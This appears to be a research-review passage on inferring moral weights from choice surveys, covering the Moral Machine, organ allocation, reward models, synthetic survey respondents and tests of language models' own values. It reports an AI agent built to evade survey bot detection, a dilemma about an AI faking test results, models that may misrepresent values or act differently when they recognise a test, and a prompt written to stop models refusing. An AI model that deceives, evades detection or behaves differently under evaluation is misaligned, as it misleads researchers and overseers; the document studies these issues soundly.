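The best-known attempt is *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which used a website to show visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, killing someone either way, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 accidents, and the site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

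The accidents varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues estimated an AMCE for each. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also strongly preferred to spare humans over animals and more lives over fewer. Preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status were weaker. None of the six personal characteristics the researchers examined, such as income and religiosity, reversed any preference, but the strength of some preferences differed substantially between groups of countries.

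The researchers compared these weights with rules that a German ethics commission had proposed in 2017, but did not claim that cars should follow the weights. One rule puts human life ahead of animal life, as the visitors did. Another prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the visitors' strongest preferences. Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion here, but should expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

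Real cars will rarely face a clear choice between two deaths. According to Inside Science, the researchers reply that the same trade-offs appear statistically over millions of ordinary situations, where one way of driving will kill more cyclists and another will kill more passengers.

### Turning the answers into votes

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million of the visitors to build a system to make such decisions. They fitted a random utility model with normal errors, like Thurstone's, to each voter's answers, then combined the individual models into one. When a car faces a dilemma, the system uses the combined model to predict how voters would rank the available outcomes and applies a voting rule to those rankings.

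Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in their system, even though different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. The outcome with the highest typical utility in the combined model wins or ties for first place under all the common rules, including the Borda count.

This works because the combined model has already averaged out the voters' disagreements. As with the AMCE, the winner can therefore be an outcome that most voters would reject, whichever rule the system uses.

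Noothigattu and colleagues intend the vote only for cases where the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it. If the German rule on personal features were law, the system could still consider the number of victims, but not their age or sex.

### What a forced choice can hide

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to pick one of two outcomes, so they couldn't say that a car should ignore a feature such as gender. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to test whether this mattered. When people had to choose whether cars should be programmed to save men or women, 87.7% chose women. When a separate group could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did.

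In a reply published with the article, the Moral Machine researchers point out that visitors could have ignored sex when they chose, which would have made its estimated effect zero. That is true, but someone who slightly prefers saving women may still believe that a car should not consider sex, and a forced choice records only the preference.

The researchers also object to the wording, because the first two options mentioned killing while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. One could just as accurately say that the car should "indiscriminately kill" both groups. In a second study, Bigman and Gray changed the third option to deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though the sample was also different. Still, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore sex and 84.7% wanted them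 to ignore status.

After their 13 decisions, visitors to the Moral Machine could set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common setting for sex, fitness and status was equal treatment. For status, this contradicted their earlier choices, which had favoured people of high status. For age, however, most visitors still favoured the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's first sample wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Each slider started at the position implied by the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers. A developer can be fairly confident that people want cars to ignore sex and status, but two reasonable ways of asking about age gave conflicting answers.

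### Breaking ties between kidney patients

A kidney exchange lets patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, and several sets may tie. Freedman and colleagues (2020) used a survey to break these ties. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, 289 online workers compared eight simplified types of patient. Freedman's team estimated a weight for each type, and the algorithm picked the tied set with the highest total weight.

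These weights describe the odds of being chosen. If people pick a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's weight is nine times as large. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the young patient nine times as valuable to society, but adding up the weights assumes it does.

Adding the weights can favor a different set of swaps than adding the utilities behind them. Suppose one set helps one patient with a weight of 9 and two with a weight of 1 each, and another set helps three patients with a weight of 3 each. The weights total 11 and 9, which favors the first set. In the logit model, a weight is the exponential of a utility, so the utilities are 2.20, 0 and 0 in the first set and 1.10 each in the second. These total 2.20 and 3.30, which favors the second set. The survey answers don't show which total measures the benefit to society.

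The result also depends on how carefully people answered. If the scale parameter were half as large, the weights of 9 and 3 would shrink to 3 and about 1.7. The totals would then be 5.0 and 5.2, so the second set would win even when the algorithm adds weights. The consequences are limited, because the algorithm uses the weights only to break ties and the same number of patients receive a kidney either way.

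### Asking about the results of a heart policy

The United States ranks patients waiting for a lung by a score that adds up weighted attributes, and it is considering the same system for hearts. To help set the weights, officials invited people to say which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, should matter more if all else is equal. As in the object case of best-worst scaling, such answers don't show how much of one attribute should offset a given amount of another.

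*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, which is that questions about patients or their attributes make people choose the means, but they care about the result. Someone may want fewer deaths on the waiting list without knowing which priority rule would achieve that. The researchers therefore asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of a national policy. In one example, option B gave patients 0.7 more years of life per donated heart than option A, but 55 fewer disadvantaged patients received a transplant each year.

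Each answer ruled out every set of weights under which the rejected option would have scored higher, and the program chose the next question to narrow the remaining possibilities as much as it could. After at most 30 questions, it switched to a slower method that is certain to reach the desired accuracy if the answers are consistent. People needed about 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. The researchers excluded those who gave up early.

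Everyone answered ten more questions as a check on the weights. Each person's weights predicted 75.8% of their answers, or 80.0% after excluding questions where the person found the options too close to call. Language models that were also given people's explanations of their choices did no better. For the 13 people who had written explanations, the weights predicted 82.3% of the answers and the best language model predicted 79.2%.

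The researchers then averaged the weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the result. They simulated this policy, the current policy and a simple policy that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life. The simulations used patients and donors from April to December 2019.

| Outcome | Average weight | Standard deviation across people | Current policy | Simple policy | Trained policy |
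|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplants, patients from poor areas | 0.09 | 0.08 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplants, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
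| Miles a heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Score, relative to perfect foresight | | | 66% | 92% | 95% |

The trained policy scores far above the current one, but little of the improvement comes from the survey. The trained policy does better on everything except distance, so it would score higher under almost any weights, and the simple policy reaches 92% without using the survey.

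The weights matter for the choice between the two new policies. Compared with the simple policy, the trained one yields 0.11 fewer years of life per donor and an overall transplant rate 0.3 percentage points lower. But it raises the transplant rate by 5.4 points among patients from poor areas and by 3.3 points among those who are hard to match. Respondents disagreed a good deal about how much weight to give hard-to-match patients (mean 0.10, standard deviation 0.16), and a sample of 26 academics is too small and too unusual to settle that for a country. The weights also depend on the ranges chosen for the outcomes, as importance shares do, because the researchers rescaled the outcomes to run from 0 to 1.

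Asking about results has its own drawback, because people who are asked only about national averages can't say how they want individual decisions to be made. Two policies could have the same six numbers even if one often passes over the patient who has waited longest. The job seekers described earlier seemed to value explanations and appeals partly for their own sake, and people may also care about how organs are allocated, apart from the results.

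### Models that follow how people decide

The heart study assumes that people add up weighted outcomes, but people choosing between kidney patients don't always do that. In interviews, some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, and others simply counted the features that favoured each patient.

Suppose someone considers having dependents as important as three extra years of life, whether there is one dependent or four. A straight line fitted to this pattern, over zero to four dependents, makes each dependent worth about 0.6 years. If one patient has four dependents and another has one but would gain one more year of life than the first, the straight line puts the first patient ahead by 0.8 years, but the person making the choice would pick the second.

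Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, model a person's decision in two stages. First, the person edits each feature, for example by ignoring it, reducing it to "none" or "any", or giving each additional unit less weight. How they edit one feature may depend on the others. Second, the person combines the edited features, perhaps by counting them or using a logit. The researchers estimate the edits from each person's choices. In a kidney allocation task, these models predicted choices at least as well as earlier models.

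Dummy coding can also reveal that the number of dependents doesn't matter, so an ordinary DCE with enough answers can provide part of the gain. The two-stage model's advantage is that it gives a readable rule for each respondent, such as "any dependents count, but their number doesn't", and the respondent can say whether that is what they meant. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that people decided this way, because different rules can predict the same choices.

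A system also probably shouldn't copy every shortcut people take. A person may count features because comparing eight of them is tiring, but a computer doesn't get tired. Cousins and colleagues aim for models that reflect human reasoning, partly because people may not trust a system that decides differently. But a patient who was denied a kidney because of a shortcut would have good reason to object.

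### The same formula in reward models

Developers of language models already use weights inferred from choices. They show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a neural network called a reward model to give the preferred response a higher score. They usually model people's choices with the logit for two options, using this score in place of V. They then train the language model to write responses with high scores.

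In the assistant survey, the researcher varies error rates and refusals separately, so they can tell the effects apart. In the data for a reward model, people usually compare responses that language models happened to write, and nobody varies the attributes by design. If accurate responses also tend to be longer, the reward model can't easily separate the effect of accuracy on people's choices from the effect of length. A language model trained on its scores may then write longer answers that are no more accurate.

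Pooling the comparisons can also hide disagreement. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) study leaderboards, which use the same formula to give each language model a single score. In their invented example, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, a cycle that no set of scores can represent. When the researchers divided votes from a real leaderboard by language, a single model was the best choice for users as a whole, but a mixture of four models best protected the worst-served language group.

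### What people reward in AI responses

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people say they want from a language model with what they reward when they rate its answers. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants rated the importance of attributes such as safety and factual accuracy, then held about six conversations each. Up to four language models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

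Length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings, though the opening survey hadn't asked about it. Responses one standard deviation longer than others to the same message scored 5.6 points higher. Language typical of refusals was associated with scores 2.1 points lower, and phrases expressing caution made almost no difference.

The researchers chose a text feature to stand for each of seven attributes, such as cautious phrases for safety. People's stated priorities did not predict which features raised their ratings. People who gave an attribute a higher priority put only 0.09 points more weight on its text feature, with a standard error of 0.08. But they did give higher ratings to language models that other participants perceived as strong on that attribute, with a corresponding difference of 0.93 points. This difference disappeared when the researchers matched priorities with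 the wrong attributes.

One explanation is that people know what they want and that counting cautious phrases is a poor measure of safety. Chen and colleagues also note that averaging many people's perceptions makes them more reliable than a single text feature, which could explain part of the gap. Either way, a developer can't tell from a high weight on "safety" what to change in a response. Specific requests were more useful. People who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in others.

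Personal information barely helped predict which responses people would prefer. A model with the same weights for everyone put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. Adding information about the individual improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points, and stated priorities produced no detectable improvement. A better shared model, without personal information, added 1.11 points.

However, people's weights on length varied so much that about 9% of people would prefer shorter responses if the weights followed a normal curve. Six conversations were too few to identify those people. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. A survey that varied length and accuracy by design would provide more information from the same number of answers, and Chen and colleagues recommend a controlled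 study of this kind.

### What explicit weights make possible

An AI assistant trades errors against refusals whether or not anyone measures the weights. A developer who adjusts a safety filter until it feels right has chosen an exchange rate without stating it. At the assistant survey's rate of four wrongful refusals per percentage point of errors, cutting wrongful refusals from 15 to 1 per 100 would justify an increase of 3.5 percentage points in errors. Anyone can read that figure and object to it before the developer builds the system. A reward model might apply the same rate, but nobody could find that rate by inspecting the network.

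This figure is uncertain. With 84 respondents, the confidence interval for the refusals coefficient implies that the same cut could justify an increase in errors of 2.3 to 4.7 points. A cautious developer could cap the increase at 2.3 points.

Finally, a survey can show who disagrees. In the heart study, the spread of the weights shows that respondents disagree about how much priority to give patients who are hard to match. A committee that announced a single weight might have disagreed just as much without anyone outside knowing. These are good reasons to prefer measured weights to unstated ones, but they don't show that an AI system should follow the measured weights.

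### One weight for every request

The 3.5-point increase in the error rate might be acceptable for film recommendations, but the assistant could instead be answering 1,000 legitimate questions about drug doses. With 15 refusals per 100 and a 2% error rate, it answers 850 and gets 17 wrong. With one refusal per 100 and a 5.5% error rate, it answers 990 and gets about 54 wrong. Following the exchange rate would mean giving about 37 more people a wrong dose so that 140 more people get an answer.

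Respondents never agreed to that. They saw an overall error rate and probably thought of their usual requests. If 5% of those requests concerned medicines, a coefficient of −0.20 could be the average of −1.00 for medicines and about −0.16 for everything else. The PRISM data also suggest that one set of weights doesn't fit every conversation. When the topic was controversial, the reward for length was larger and the penalty for refusals was smaller.

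The obvious remedy is to run a separate survey for each context. If a survey about drug doses gives an errors coefficient of −1.00 and the refusals coefficient is still −0.05, the same cut in refusals justifies only 0.7 points more errors. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, likewise concludes that developers have to interpret abstract values in the context where a system will work.

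But a general assistant has too many contexts to survey, and some requests belong to several. The assistant would also have to recognise questions about doses, and would apply the wrong weights whenever it failed. It seems sensible to run separate surveys for the few kinds of request where errors do the most harm and to use general weights for the rest. Separate surveys don't solve the problem of wording, which changed many answers about equality within a single context. The developer could ask the same question in two or three ways and rely only on weights that stay about the same.

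### Values that act as limits

In a logit model, a large enough gain in one attribute can make up for any loss in another. Many people don't think about discrimination that way. In Bigman and Gray's third study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred to allow a car on the road that considered only features such as the number of victims, rather than one that also considered age, sex and status. A small weight on sex would not satisfy them, because sex would still decide some cases.

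A developer can handle such values by setting limits first and then using weights only to choose among the options those limits allow. Noothigattu and colleagues treat the law as such a limit. The table applies the general coefficients to three possible settings for questions about drug doses.

| Setting | Errors | Wrongful refusals per 100 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 20 | −1.20 |
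| Moderate | 2% | 12 | −1.00 |
| Lenient | 4% | 1 | −0.85 |

Using the weights alone, the developer would choose the lenient setting. With a 2% limit on errors, the developer would choose the moderate one. The limit protects people who would otherwise receive wrong doses, and the weights still keep the assistant from refusing more than it needs to.

Setting a limit still involves a trade-off, however. If the limit were zero errors, the assistant could meet it only by refusing every question about doses, and some people would then guess. Whoever sets a limit above zero accepts some wrong doses in return for some answers. A fixed limit can also give odd results near the boundary. A setting with 2.1% errors and no wrongful refusals would fail, although hardly anyone would prefer the moderate setting to it. Limits work best for things a system can leave out, such as a victim's sex, and less well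 for risks it can only reduce.

### When a popular weight is wrong

Even a precise weight that people apply consistently may be unjust. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that checking an algorithm against the Moral Machine data uses survey answers as a proxy for moral facts. The check measures how closely the algorithm agrees with the respondents, who may be mistaken. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) adds that leaving race and ethnicity out of the data is itself an ethical choice. If the public's answers were a sufficient guide, there would be no reason to leave anything out. Bigman and Gray similarly argue that if the Moral Machine had forced people to choose between Black and white victims, the answers might well have revealed a racial bias, but few people would want self-driving cars to act on it.

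Noothigattu and colleagues quote a paper by Conitzer and colleagues which argues that combining many people's judgments cancels out individual mistakes. This defense of surveys holds if people make different mistakes. Suppose one of two options is morally better, and each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of picking it. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and a larger sample will make a correct majority even less likely.

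Deliberation before the survey might reduce shared mistakes. Respondents could learn what happens to people who take a wrong dose, hear from patients and from people whom assistants have refused to help, and discuss the trade-off before they choose. The Moral Machine's sliders suggest that even brief reflection can matter, since most visitors who had favoured high-status people set the status slider to equality. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some respondents to deliberate and comparing the two groups' exchange rates. A difference would show that deliberation changed the weights, but not that it improved them, because the organisers choose the speakers and confident participants can sway the others.

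Deliberation also takes time, so fewer people can take part. With 30 participants instead of 84, the cut from 15 refusals to one could justify an increase in errors of anywhere from 1.5 to 5.5 points. A developer would have to decide whether a rough estimate of what people think after discussion is a better guide than a more precise estimate of what they think before it.

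## Language models as respondents and as subjects

A developer who has the budget to survey only 30 people might use a language model to simulate the answers of 3,000 more. Researchers also give language models choice tasks without asking them to simulate people, to measure the weights the models themselves apply. A model that imitates people well may still apply different weights when it acts as an assistant, so accurate imitation would be little evidence of the model's own weights.

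### Answering as someone else

In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published conjoint experiments with language models in place of people. The topics were immigration, climate migration, climate agreements, housing and, in two studies, the sex of political candidates. For each real respondent, they wrote a persona, such as a 35-year-old man in California with a college education, a middle income and centrist politics. They gave the model this persona and the survey's introduction, then had it choose between the same pairs of profiles that the real person had seen.

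They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2024 or 2025. They left out models that reason at length before answering, partly because of the cost.

| What had to match | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the chosen profiles had each level | Matched for every model in all 13 setups |
| Which complete profiles people chose | Differed significantly in 73% of 165 comparisons |
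| Each person's own choices | No model reached the required score of 0.7 |
| Direction of the average effects (AMCEs) | Usually right for about 70% of levels or more |
| Size of the average effects | Often wrong by more than 5 percentage points |
| Effects within subgroups | Matched less well than the overall effects |

The first result is weak evidence, because random clicking could pass the main test. In the assistant survey, about 44% of the profiles people chose would have a 2% error rate, 33% a 6% rate and 23% a 10% rate. With random clicking, each rate would appear in a third of the chosen profiles. These two distributions are 0.09 apart on the measure that Hung and colleagues used, which runs from 0 to 1, and the test allowed a difference of up to 0.3.

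The third test is arguably too strict. When tasks have two options and people choose each about equally often, the score is close to the share of matching choices. In the repeated DCEs described earlier, people matched their own answers only 59% to 80% of the time after weeks or months, so even a perfect copy of a person might fail.

The average effects are more informative. An error of 5 percentage points is large, since that is the median size of an AMCE in 15 highly cited conjoint experiments. The share of synthetic estimates inside the human 95% confidence intervals rarely exceeded 70%, whereas about 83% of estimates from a second human sample of the same size would fall inside them. For climate agreements, the models' estimates had the right directions but badly wrong sizes, so exchange rates calculated from those sizes could be badly wrong too.

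The models did worse on effects within groups of respondents. In the housing study, the median correlation between human and synthetic effects was below zero for some of these comparisons. Hung and colleagues point to a known tendency of language models to reduce varied opinions to the most common one. The models would therefore be least helpful to a developer who wants to know which users disagree.

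Switching models often changed an estimate by more than its sampling error, and no model was consistently best, so a researcher could pick whichever one gave the answer they wanted. Even these mixed results may overstate how well the models perform, because the original findings were public and the models may have learned them in training.

### What synthetic answers can be used for

Hung and colleagues consider synthetic respondents suitable for pilots and low-stakes exploration. A synthetic pilot can reveal a broken questionnaire or an error in the analysis code. It can't replace think-aloud interviews, because it doesn't show how people understand the questions. Synthetic estimates could also serve as priors for a Bayesian design, since the final weights would still come from people.

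Generating more synthetic respondents doesn't correct a model's bias. Suppose the model's answers give a coefficient of −1.60 for keeping conversations, when the true value is −0.80. Private conversations would then appear to be worth $40 a month instead of $20. With 10,000 synthetic respondents, the confidence interval would be narrow but centred around $40.

Brauner's survey tool uses AI with less risk. It can turn each profile into a short text or a picture, but people still make the choices. The researcher has to check the generated texts and pictures, because a picture of a care robot, for example, may include details that are not among the attributes but affect what people choose.

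### AI answers in online panels

Some participants in online surveys now use AI without telling the researcher. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, reported use approaches one third in online tasks that involve a lot of writing. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They found signs of AI-written answers from under 10% of participants recruited through Prolific and over 80% of those recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers could not confirm who had used AI, and they found no agents (programs that complete a whole survey on their own).

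Sean Westwood of Dartmouth built such an agent, which evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. It is less clear how many are taking surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests designed to catch AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been inattentive people. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a more reassuring study, in which Prolific's detection tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. The study's lead author works for Prolific, which has an interest in that result.

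AI agents may not stay rare in surveys, because they are getting cheaper. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each. Three used only free software and cost only electricity to run. The others cost $0.04 to $1.81 per survey, and human participants had earned £0.75. No single check caught all nine agents, but their written answers differed from people's much more than their timing or ratings did.

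Written answers are not a complete defence. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing text detectors did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. This is compatible with Rilla and colleagues' finding, because they compared the average of many answers with the human average, whereas a detector has to classify each respondent individually.

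Choice experiments are particularly vulnerable to AI agents answering in place of people, since respondents mostly click and write little. Agents could also do more harm than careless people, because an agent with steady preferences changes the exchange rates between attributes, while random clicking shrinks all the coefficients by similar amounts and leaves those rates roughly intact. In a task where two assistants differ only in privacy, 69% of people with the usual coefficients choose the private one. If 10% of the sample were agents that always chose privacy, the figure would be 72%. Assuming the price coefficient stayed the same, private conversations would then appear to be worth about $24 a month instead of $20, or about $37 with 40% agents. A developer who built these weights into an assistant would partly be copying the preferences of another AI system.

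The agents in this example would also repeat their answers perfectly, so repeating a task wouldn't reveal them. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and including questions aimed at AI. Blocking copy and paste is less promising because it lowered data quality on Mechanical Turk. Researchers could also run the same choice tasks in person with a small group and check whether the exchange rates agree.

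### Asking models what they value

When the model itself is the subject, the simplest method is to have it rate a list of values. This fails with models as it does with people, because they can rate every value as important without showing which ones they would give up. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, examined eight models from 2024 in detail, chosen because their answers were the most consistent. Five of them, including o1-preview and DeepSeek-V3, consistently rated every responsible-AI value as very or extremely important.

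Yamani and colleagues then asked the models to choose between pairs of values. The models consistently put safety ahead of human autonomy and transparency, and generally put privacy and fairness ahead of performance. But when the same models ranked requirements for a software product, performance came first or second in three of the four settings. This may be an inconsistency, but the requirements also differed in content. Someone can value fairness more than performance in general and still put a particular performance requirement first because the product wouldn't work without it.

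### Choosing in dilemmas

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to direct questions with their choices in AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system finds that another has been faking test results, but reporting the fraud would halt trials that are helping dying patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled each action with the values that support it, from a list of 16. If a model chooses to report the fraud, that counts as a win for truthfulness over the values that support staying silent.

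The researchers turned these wins and losses into Elo ratings, which were invented for chess players. With d for the difference between two ratings, the chance that the higher-rated value wins is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the two-option logit in different units. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 0.58 units of utility, or a 64% chance of winning.

The ranking of 16 values from the dilemmas had a correlation of −0.12 with the ranking from direct questions for GPT-4o, and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. Direct questions were therefore a poor guide to the models' choices. The results don't show that the choices reversed the stated rankings, because with only 16 values a correlation has to be about 0.50 in either direction to differ significantly from zero.

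Chiu and colleagues call the choices "revealed preferences", but economists would classify both rankings as stated preferences, because the models only said what they would do. The difference between the rankings resembles the one between the object case and a DCE, because a dilemma specifies how much privacy or care is at stake and a direct question doesn't. People's rankings might therefore differ between the two formats as well. The dilemmas also didn't vary the values independently, so privacy's rating would be too high if it often appeared on the same side as other popular values.

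Chiu and colleagues ran the dilemmas on more than 20 models. The leading models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all ranked privacy first or second. Their rankings of care differed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 placing it in the top three and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet placing it tenth or eleventh. Giving models more time to reason made little difference.

### Eight models from 2026

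*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) tested eight newer models in March and April 2026, though most were smaller or cheaper ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models made 366,120 forced choices. About a third concerned values, and the rest concerned types of evidence and sources of information. The values came from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten. Four models most often chose universalism, meaning concern for all people and nature, and the other four most often chose security.

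The setting changed the weights considerably. In dilemmas about defence, security ranked first for six of the eight models. In these dilemmas, power won 66% of its comparisons for Grok 4.1 Fast but only 12% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These comparisons between models are uncertain because each model wrote its own dilemmas. One may have pitted security against a minor gain in freedom and another against a major one. Differences in stakes also complicate the results on consistency. Each combination of values and circumstances came in five versions, and the models made the same choice in all five 57% to 69% of the time. If all the combinations were equally hard, a model that picked its preferred value 90% to 93% of the time would produce these figures. Lee attributes the changes to framing, since the models repeated 92% to 99% of their choices when they received the same prompt weeks later. But a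 change could also be justified if the new story raised the stakes.

Lee also reports that at least three of the five choices agreed in every case, but this is guaranteed when there are only two options. The study ranks values but does not give exchange rates between them. Lee founded the organisation that runs the benchmark, and the benchmark's scenarios are unpublished.

### What can distort a model's answers

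The order of the options can matter more than their content. Suppose a model chooses privacy over care 90% of the time when privacy comes first and 30% when it comes second. The average of 60% looks like a mild preference for privacy. In a logit model, the preference adds 0.68 units of utility and first place adds 1.52. Showing every pair in both orders lets the researcher separate the two effects. Researchers also need to vary the wording. When Yamani and colleagues replaced terms with near-synonyms, such as "justice" for "fairness", the top five values stayed the same for seven of the eight models.

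Refusals are harder to handle. The safeguards in Llama 3.2 misclassified the immigration survey as a request to promote discrimination, so Hung and colleagues wrote a longer prompt instructing the models not to refuse. With that prompt, at least 97% of the answers were usable in every run. But when a study measures the model's own values, a refusal may be informative. Forcing an answer or dropping the task removes evidence that the model objects to the choice, much as deleting "irrational" respondents can remove the people with the strongest views.

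A model may also answer differently if it treats the question as a test. Chiu and colleagues used dilemmas partly because models can misrepresent their values when asked directly. But a dilemma is also easy to recognise as a test if it begins by telling the model it is an AI system with a secret to keep. The choices a model makes during ordinary work, such as whether to answer a user's medical question, would be better evidence of its values.

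A forced choice produces an answer even when there is no preference. Yamani and colleagues gave the models an undecided option, and the two Gemini Flash models and Phi-4 chose it in more than half of their answers about fairness and privacy. Without that option, their answers to the same questions would have produced a ranking.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, can hide this problem. For a model that answers immediately with a single word, the chance of each option is proportional to exp(V/T), where V is the option's score and T is the temperature, so the scale parameter s equals 1/T. At a temperature of zero, which Lee used, the model always gives its most likely answer, so a preference of 51 to 49 looks the same as one of 99 to 1.

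### Comparing a model's exchange rates with people's

To compare a model with a human sample, the researcher should give both the same tasks, levels and instructions. The question has to make sense for both. "Which would you buy?" makes little sense for a model, which doesn't pay for an assistant, but both can answer which of two assistants a hospital should offer its patients. The model should answer without a persona, because its answers would otherwise describe the persona. The tasks should also be new, and Hung and colleagues suggest testing models before the human results are published.

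The researcher can then fit a logit to each set of choices, sampled at a temperature above zero so that a model's answer can vary when two options are close. The model figures in this table are invented.

| | Errors, per percentage point | Refusals, per 100 requests | Refusals worth one percentage point of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.20 | −0.05 | 4 |
| Model 1 | −0.80 | −0.20 | 4 |
| Model 2 | −0.60 | −0.06 | 10 |

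Model 1 would accept four extra refusals to avoid an error, as people would. Its coefficients are four times as large as people's because it chooses more consistently. Model 2 would accept ten extra refusals to avoid an error, even though its coefficient for refusals is the closest to people's.

The researcher should not calculate a model's margin of error as if 1,000 answers to one prompt came from 1,000 people. Instead, they should write the tasks in perhaps 20 different ways, estimate the exchange rate for each and report how much it varies. If Model 2's rate ran from 3 to 25 depending on the wording, the model would have no stable rate to compare. It also helps to compare the model's rate with the spread of people's rates as well as their average, since a rate of ten might be common among people who use an assistant for medical questions.

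Finally, the researcher can check whether the model acts on the rate it gives in the survey. If an error counts as much as four refusals, an assistant should answer a legitimate question only when the chance of a wrong answer is below 1 in 4. If an error counts as much as ten refusals, the limit is 1 in 10. The researcher can give the assistant questions of varying difficulty, measure how often it gets each kind wrong when made to answer, and find the error rate above which it declines to answer when given the choice. An assistant that gives a rate of four in the survey but declines questions with an error rate above 10% may be applying a rate of ten, or it may be overestimating its chance of being wrong. Asking how confident it is in each answer, and comparing that with how often it is right, would help distinguish these explanations.
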